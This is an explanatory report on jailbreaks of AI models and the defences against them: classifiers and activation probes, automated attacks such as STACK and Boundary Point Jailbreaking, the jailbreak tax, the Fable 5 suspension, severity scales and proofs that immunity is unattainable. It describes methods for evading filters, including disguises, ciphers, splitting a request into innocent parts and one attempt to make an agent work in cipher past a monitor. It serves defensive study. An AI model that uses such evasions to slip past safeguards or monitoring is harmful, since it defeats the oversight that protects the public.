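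The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A grading program told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company monitoring a live service could update them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to the original classifiers. They had found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or get the model to answer in terms that looked harmless without the question. The original output classifier checked only the answer, so it missed some of these attacks. The new classifier evaluates each part of the answer together with the request.

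Disguises of this kind also hurt the attacker, because they make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. A filter that forces attackers to use such disguises can therefore make jailbreaks less useful even when it fails to stop them. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

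Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, so the final design starts with a probe. If *h* is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, the probe computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w* · *h* + *b*)])

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The result is an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed *h* in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one for a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

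The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with almost equal weight. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused only 0.05%. The probe can be oversensitive because the classifier corrects most of its false alarms. However, an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. Bayoumi and colleagues found the same danger in their first design.

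The two layers also complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's judgements correlated less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' judgements did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe reads the model's internal numbers while the classifier reads the text.

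The table compares four designs. A high-risk attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Red-teamers' queries | Computing cost (original = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
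| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses less compute, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the original design's rate, testers would find 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions changed between tests. The researchers compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own measurements the original design's rate was only 0.073%.

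Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. The paid participants had also found none for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand the best attackers.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

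### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

Anthropic combined filters with access checks when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, while other users got Fable 5 with classifiers. Both have the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, and calls a request "dual use" if it could help either attackers or defenders.

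| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

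Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission. A request for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness, may not show whether the owner has agreed. A classifier that sees only text can't determine this, so Anthropic relies on verifying customers for this category.

Fable 5 also has what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The classifiers let through only requests that look very clearly safe, deliberately blocking some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more harmful requests that look borderline. It also means a jailbreak may unblock only material inside the margin, such as routine defensive work, and nothing dangerous. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

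When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the service tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so legitimate users still get an answer. This mainly protects against misuse of Fable 5's exceptional abilities, and Opus 4.8 could still give harmful help. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 on phishing and ransomware.

Amazon researchers found a bypass that led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

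These filters cover only chosen subjects, which is one likely reason Franco found Fable 5.1 far easier to jailbreak on psychological manipulation than on phishing and ransomware.

### What false alarms cost

SecurityWeek reported at launch that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any switch to a weaker model, but the filters placed a heavy burden on some users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company chose this over delaying the release for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

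*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers found the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. On a test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap may not be due entirely to the weaker model.

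Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic also initially hid safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. After criticism, it apologised and made them visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

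Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, with advice from experts, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier, and switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually pass the classifier, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5.

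The next model, Fable 5.1, produced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic allowed more uses. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying that customers could now use the model to find software weaknesses but not to develop exploits for them. The rest of the improvement may have come from better classifiers.

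*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about another 55% with Fable 5.2 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research remain blocked, but organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for each field. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. They could be as robust with fewer blocks if the classifiers have become more accurate, but a count of blocks can't show that they have.

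### Attacks designed for layered defences

Many published jailbreaks predate services with several layers of filters, so their failure against such a service is weak evidence that it is secure. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested layered defences by building one from open-weight models, with filters before and after a model trained to refuse. The full paper, *STACK*, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

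The persuasion attack PAP got no answers from the filtered model to the requests in ClearHarm, a dataset about catastrophic misuse. STACK, which the researchers designed to defeat the layers of such a defence, succeeded on 71% of them. STACK did worse than PAP against the model without filters, so PAP probably scored 0% mostly because it was the wrong attack for this defence.

The 71% success rate depended on the attacker knowing which layer had blocked a request, which some commercial services revealed at the time. When the researchers developed the attack on one system and used it on another they could not observe, the success rate was 33%. They recommend that services make all refusals look the same and take the same amount of time, and that developers avoid using publicly available models as filters.

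The test system used smaller models and less elaborate training than a commercial one, but its filters were stricter than any company could accept. The researchers let them block up to 15% of harmless requests, 300 times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic. PAP still worked on some requests from another collection, StrongREJECT, because many of them have legitimate uses and PAP could make them look innocent.

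On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a more serious result against commercial defences. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker only needed to know whether the service blocked each request.

AISI scored answers to difficult questions about biological misuse by how many of the expected technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic prompting techniques added. Against GPT-5's classifier, the average score was 75.6%. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's.

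Those sums leave out most of what the attack required. AISI needed months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The work also ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. AISI identifies Anthropic's system as the one from the public challenge, so the result is not direct evidence about the 2026 successor.

The experiment also supports the case for filters. The researchers used a basic jailbreak that a person had found to get past the models' trained refusals as well. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

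Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that this was the first fully automated attack of its kind they knew of to succeed against their systems, and both have developed specific countermeasures. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough and recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### Reviewing usage and banning accounts

An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is easy to notice. If a service blocked half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. Bans are much less useful against someone who already has a working jailbreak, because they may never trigger the filter.

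Later review can catch some of those cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation.

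On Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another automated classifier, these figures would not count misuse that both missed. Claude may also be assessing a conversation in which an attacker has just deceived it. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

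A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a filter that blocks answers. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the system would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Reviewers can work through the flagged conversations in order of priority without interrupting anyone, but they can't take back an answer the user has already read.

Review also requires access to past conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covered all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is a problem for businesses with confidential data. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a system for customers whose conversations it does not retain. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system looks for misuse spread across many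 requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

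## How much harm does a successful jailbreak make possible?

The harm from a jailbreak depends on how good the model's answers are afterwards and on whether the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. Researchers have measured the quality of jailbroken answers using harmless questions. Whether the help was available elsewhere became a political dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

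### The jailbreak tax

A judge that labels an answer harmful usually can't tell whether the instructions in it would work. Even an expert wouldn't know how much the jailbreak had worsened the answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

"The Jailbreak Tax" used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder competition problems. It made three sizes of Llama 3.1 refuse these subjects, through system prompt instructions or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reworded the mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. A control version used equally odd but harmless subjects, such as unicorns and magic potions.

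The researchers then applied eight jailbreaks. If *A*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *A*ⱼ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under a jailbreak, the "jailbreak tax" is

(*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀

Refusals don't count towards *A*ⱼ, so the tax measures the quality of the answers and not how often the jailbreak works.

Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy much more than others. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%. The model normally solved 93.9% of those problems, so a 91% loss would leave it solving about 8% of the ones it answered. Fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced accuracy, and neither did filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the related method TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, and the largest loss of accuracy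 from any jailbreak was 26%.

Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss. A jailbreak's success rate also did not predict this loss, known as the jailbreak tax, so an attack with a high success rate may still produce poor answers.

Mathematics problems are unusually easy to spoil by rewriting, because changing one number changes the answer. Some of the accuracy lost under PAIR, which uses an attacking model to rewrite requests, may therefore come from damage to the question. However, the researchers also ran a version that told the attacking model to leave the question alone. A request for general advice would probably survive rewriting better.

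### Stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers repeated the measurement on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* covers five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each of 28 jailbreaks, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

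On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost only 7.7%. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: normal | Opus 4.6: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
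| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning genetic work) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning questions, which involve long, multi-step procedures, but an average of only 3.5% on the other four tests.

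Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy mainly because they are better at reading disguised text. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and a model can't answer a question it can't decode. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69).

The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Anthropic ran this automated method, which the UK AI Security Institute had developed, against its own deployed biology classifier. On three protected models, 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful requests got past the classifier. The set is small, but the result means defenders can't assume that an attack that beats the classifier will also make the model less useful.

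Jailbroken agents did much worse in a preliminary test, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out open-ended biology tasks with software tools. Nine jailbreaks cut its average score by 40%, with losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from chat, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose less performance. The researchers also tried to keep the agent working in cipher so that a monitor could not easily read its work, but it kept going back to ordinary text.

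The two studies reach different conclusions about whether capability reduces the tax, probably largely because they used different attacks. A sufficiently capable model can decode a cipher and recover the original question, but no target can recover a question that an attacking model has garbled. The Anthropic study also gave the attacker more chances to find a good way of asking.

Both studies use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a working weapon. Anthropic also tested only its own models, but its conclusion is inconvenient for a developer, which gives some reason to trust it. The researchers advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model much less capable when they argue that the model is safe to release.

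### The suspension of Fable 5

Jailbreaking a capable model adds little danger if the attacker can get equally good help from other tools. This argument was central to the dispute over Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reason for testing the safeguards was unclear.

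On 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

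The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The bypass exploited the overlap between repairing software and attacking it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so help with repairs can also show an attacker where the flaws are. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

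### The administration's case

Officials regarded the bypass as a threat to national security. They claimed that it had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If this was true, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The officials gave no technical details to support the claim.

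An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. The administration was also already worried about who could use Mythos. The White House said that an organisation in a foreign country with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before it imposed them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the concern about access to the order, but Semafor could not establish which organisation it was or how it had got access.

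The administration also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has often clashed with the company, said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

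People close to Anthropic dispute this. They told Axios that the government raised no objection when Anthropic gave notice of the release, then on 12 June gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models without explaining the threat. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach that day. All these accounts come from the parties or people close to them, and most of the sources are anonymous, so the accounts can't establish who was at fault in the talks.

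### Anthropic's case and the outside experts

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they could not have got elsewhere. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also warned that a general rule of recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases.

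Anthropic later tested this argument on older and less capable models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit. This is strong evidence if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in the result.

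The company called the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. This seems to conflict with its own categories, which list developing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. But security engineers do write demonstration exploits to check a fix, so the description may still be fair. Whether the bypass was minor depends mostly on what weaker models could do.

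Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she concluded the technique was simple and the help it produced was essential to defenders. By Kahn's account, the technique did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to autonomously find several weaknesses and combine them into an attack.

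About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that defenders were losing a valuable tool. The signatories know the field well, but many also use such models in their work and had a professional interest in getting this one back.

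Some critics suspected a political motive. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether security was the real reason. The reported concern about Chinese access is another possible explanation, and both could have played a part.

Moussouris had also predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the bypass without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier provided a narrow fix, but it also brought more false alarms, the drawback she had warned about. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in defenders' way.

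The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. The one outside expert known to have reviewed the report agreed with the company, and officials offered no public evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's distinctive abilities. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. This would be a notable concession, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but it is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

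Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had added the classifier and promised to give officials earlier access to new models and warn them promptly about significant jailbreaks. The decision to lift the controls therefore does not show that the government had changed its mind about the original danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

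The word "approve" suggests that a disputed jailbreak had changed a great deal. One person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the order was effectively a licensing regime. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In its account of the episode, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades based on what they unblock.

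| Grade | What it unblocks | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution, or ambiguous ones | Very little |
| Narrow harmful | One specific kind of harmful help | Low to moderate |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful help | Potentially severe |

A narrow jailbreak limits the attacker because most serious attacks take several steps, and it helps with only one of them.

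The grades are less useful when a narrow jailbreak unblocks something very dangerous. A technique that worked only once could still reveal a serious, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, so a jailbreak's severity depends on more than the number of requests it works on.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

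An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
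- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, scores 0.

If the four scores are *C*, *B*, *W* and *D*, the total is

*S* = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*

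and a table converts *S* into a level. There is one exception. If *C* is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

Adding the scores may seem odd for a scale whose levels are meant to grow exponentially. But suppose that the risk is roughly the product of four factors, *c*, *b*, *w* and *d*. Then

log(risk) = log *c* + log *b* + log *w* + log *d*

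so addition makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by a similar amount. Anthropic has not shown that its points work this way, and calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

Jailbreaks that pose different dangers can also get the same total score. One that greatly helps experts but is known to only one researcher could score the same as a public one that gives a modest advantage. The first should be kept secret while the developer fixes the weakness, but secrecy would be pointless for the second.

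Assessors can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous result, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with others. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

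### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by asking how severe a jailbreak would be if it made a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected computers.

In two versions of the example, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is large because the attacker learns of a flaw that affects a huge number of systems and that nobody else knows to fix. The final level also depends on the technique's breadth, ease of use and discoverability.

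In the third version, the jailbreak happens today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing, *C* is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in every version. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) calls this a shifting baseline.

The reasoning is sound for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair. It is less convincing when the baseline shifts because other AI models have become more dangerous. Suppose one company's model can be jailbroken to write a new kind of attack, and the jailbreak scores high. If five rivals then release models that will do the same, the jailbreak's capability gain falls towards zero, even though the attack has become easier to obtain. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the existing danger, so a jailbreak can score low even when that danger is large.

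Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute could have used the scale to identify the most important test, which was to give the same task to other available models and compare the results. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything the bypass unlocked, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If officials were right that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the gain was probably at or near the maximum.

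### Who should grade jailbreaks

Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software companies maintaining the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. It supports a shared scale run by an independent organisation and suggests OWASP, which already has a draft system for scoring weaknesses in AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation also involves a conflict of interest.

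Its other objection is that a technique gets the same score whether it jailbreaks a customer-service chatbot or an agent that can change a company's live systems, though the risks are very different. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic took as a model, has had the same problem in ordinary software security. It rates flaws from 0 to 10, but the scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now relies on a method that takes such circumstances into account.

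CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the severity. Its four measures overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
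| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate measure |
| How many people could get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and agents? | No separate measure | Depth |

It is also useful to consider a jailbreak's depth, because its effect on single answers can differ from its effect on work as an agent. In a preliminary test by Anthropic, jailbreaks that barely affected Opus 4.6's answers to single questions did much more damage to its work as an agent. CNAS also cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to agents. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal, since it said that testers had found no universal jailbreaks.

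A government process would avoid the developers' conflict of interest, and testing other companies' models would supply the comparison that was missing on 12 June. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, and Warner's suspicions show that people could also doubt the motives behind its grades. Publishing the scores and the reasons for them would help under either arrangement, as long as the reasons did not reveal the technique.

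The scale was not yet a settled standard in late November 2026, when Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal for grading jailbreaks would move the work from a single company to an industry body. That body's members are AI developers, so the grading may still not be independent.

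## Could any model be made immune to jailbreaks?

A general-purpose model probably can't be made immune to jailbreaks, if immunity means that no input could get forbidden help from it. Several mathematical results support this conclusion, but each depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and a developer can build a system for which some of those assumptions don't hold. For instance, a jailbreak can extract little about a dangerous subject from a model that never learned it.

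### Rare behaviour and suitable prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions, a prompt exists that can draw out any behaviour a model has some chance of showing. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one, *P*₊, and a badly behaved one, *P*₋:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

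Here α is the share of the badly behaved source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a model continues text in keeping with what came before, so a prompt changes the shares. Suppose that the prompt consists of *n* sentences typical of *P*₋. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by roughly exp(β), where β measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. After *n* sentences the odds are about

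[α / (1 − α)] · exp(β*n*)

However small α is, a long enough prompt outweighs it. The theorem puts the required length at

*n* = [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

where ε is the remaining gap between the model's average behaviour and that of the bad source.

Extra safety training adds little protection, because the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. At β = 5, making a behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence. Standing instructions to behave well help more, since the attack has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies also increase the total text the attacker needs.

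The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly, used it to write such prompts, and found that about three sentences were enough to make the ordinary chat version behave the same way. The behaviours were mild, such as being disagreeable. The method needs a second model that already shows the unwanted behaviour, and it is easier to train a model to be disagreeable than to give it expert knowledge of weapons.

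The theorem assumes that bad output has a non-zero probability, which softmax guarantees, but also that the bad source stays bad after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. Nobody can separate a real model into these two sources to check this, and the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in. The theorem also doesn't cover separate classifiers, which could block the prompt or the answer.

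*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It models the network as an analytic function, a very smooth function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere in the surrounding space. A single set of parameters therefore can't exactly satisfy one rule for harmful inputs and a different rule for harmless ones. But the proof doesn't rule out a model that comes extremely close to satisfying both, which is all a developer would ask for.

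### Forbidden results from permitted parts

Filters have limits too. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments against relying on them.

One theoretical limit concerns requests for computer programs. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It still helps explain why virus scanners make mistakes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for systems that decide what AI agents may do. Such a limit restricts usefulness more than safety, because a rulebook can always keep out unsafe programs by refusing some safe ones too.

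Another argument applies even to short texts. A user and a sufficiently capable model could agree on a code that replaces each forbidden answer with a permitted one. A filter that sees only the coded answer cannot detect whether the user has the key, so it would have to block every answer to be certain of blocking forbidden content.

The third is the "mosaic" argument, which extends the idea of dividing a task into innocent-looking parts. If a harmful whole *w* consists of parts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that joins them, then

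*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

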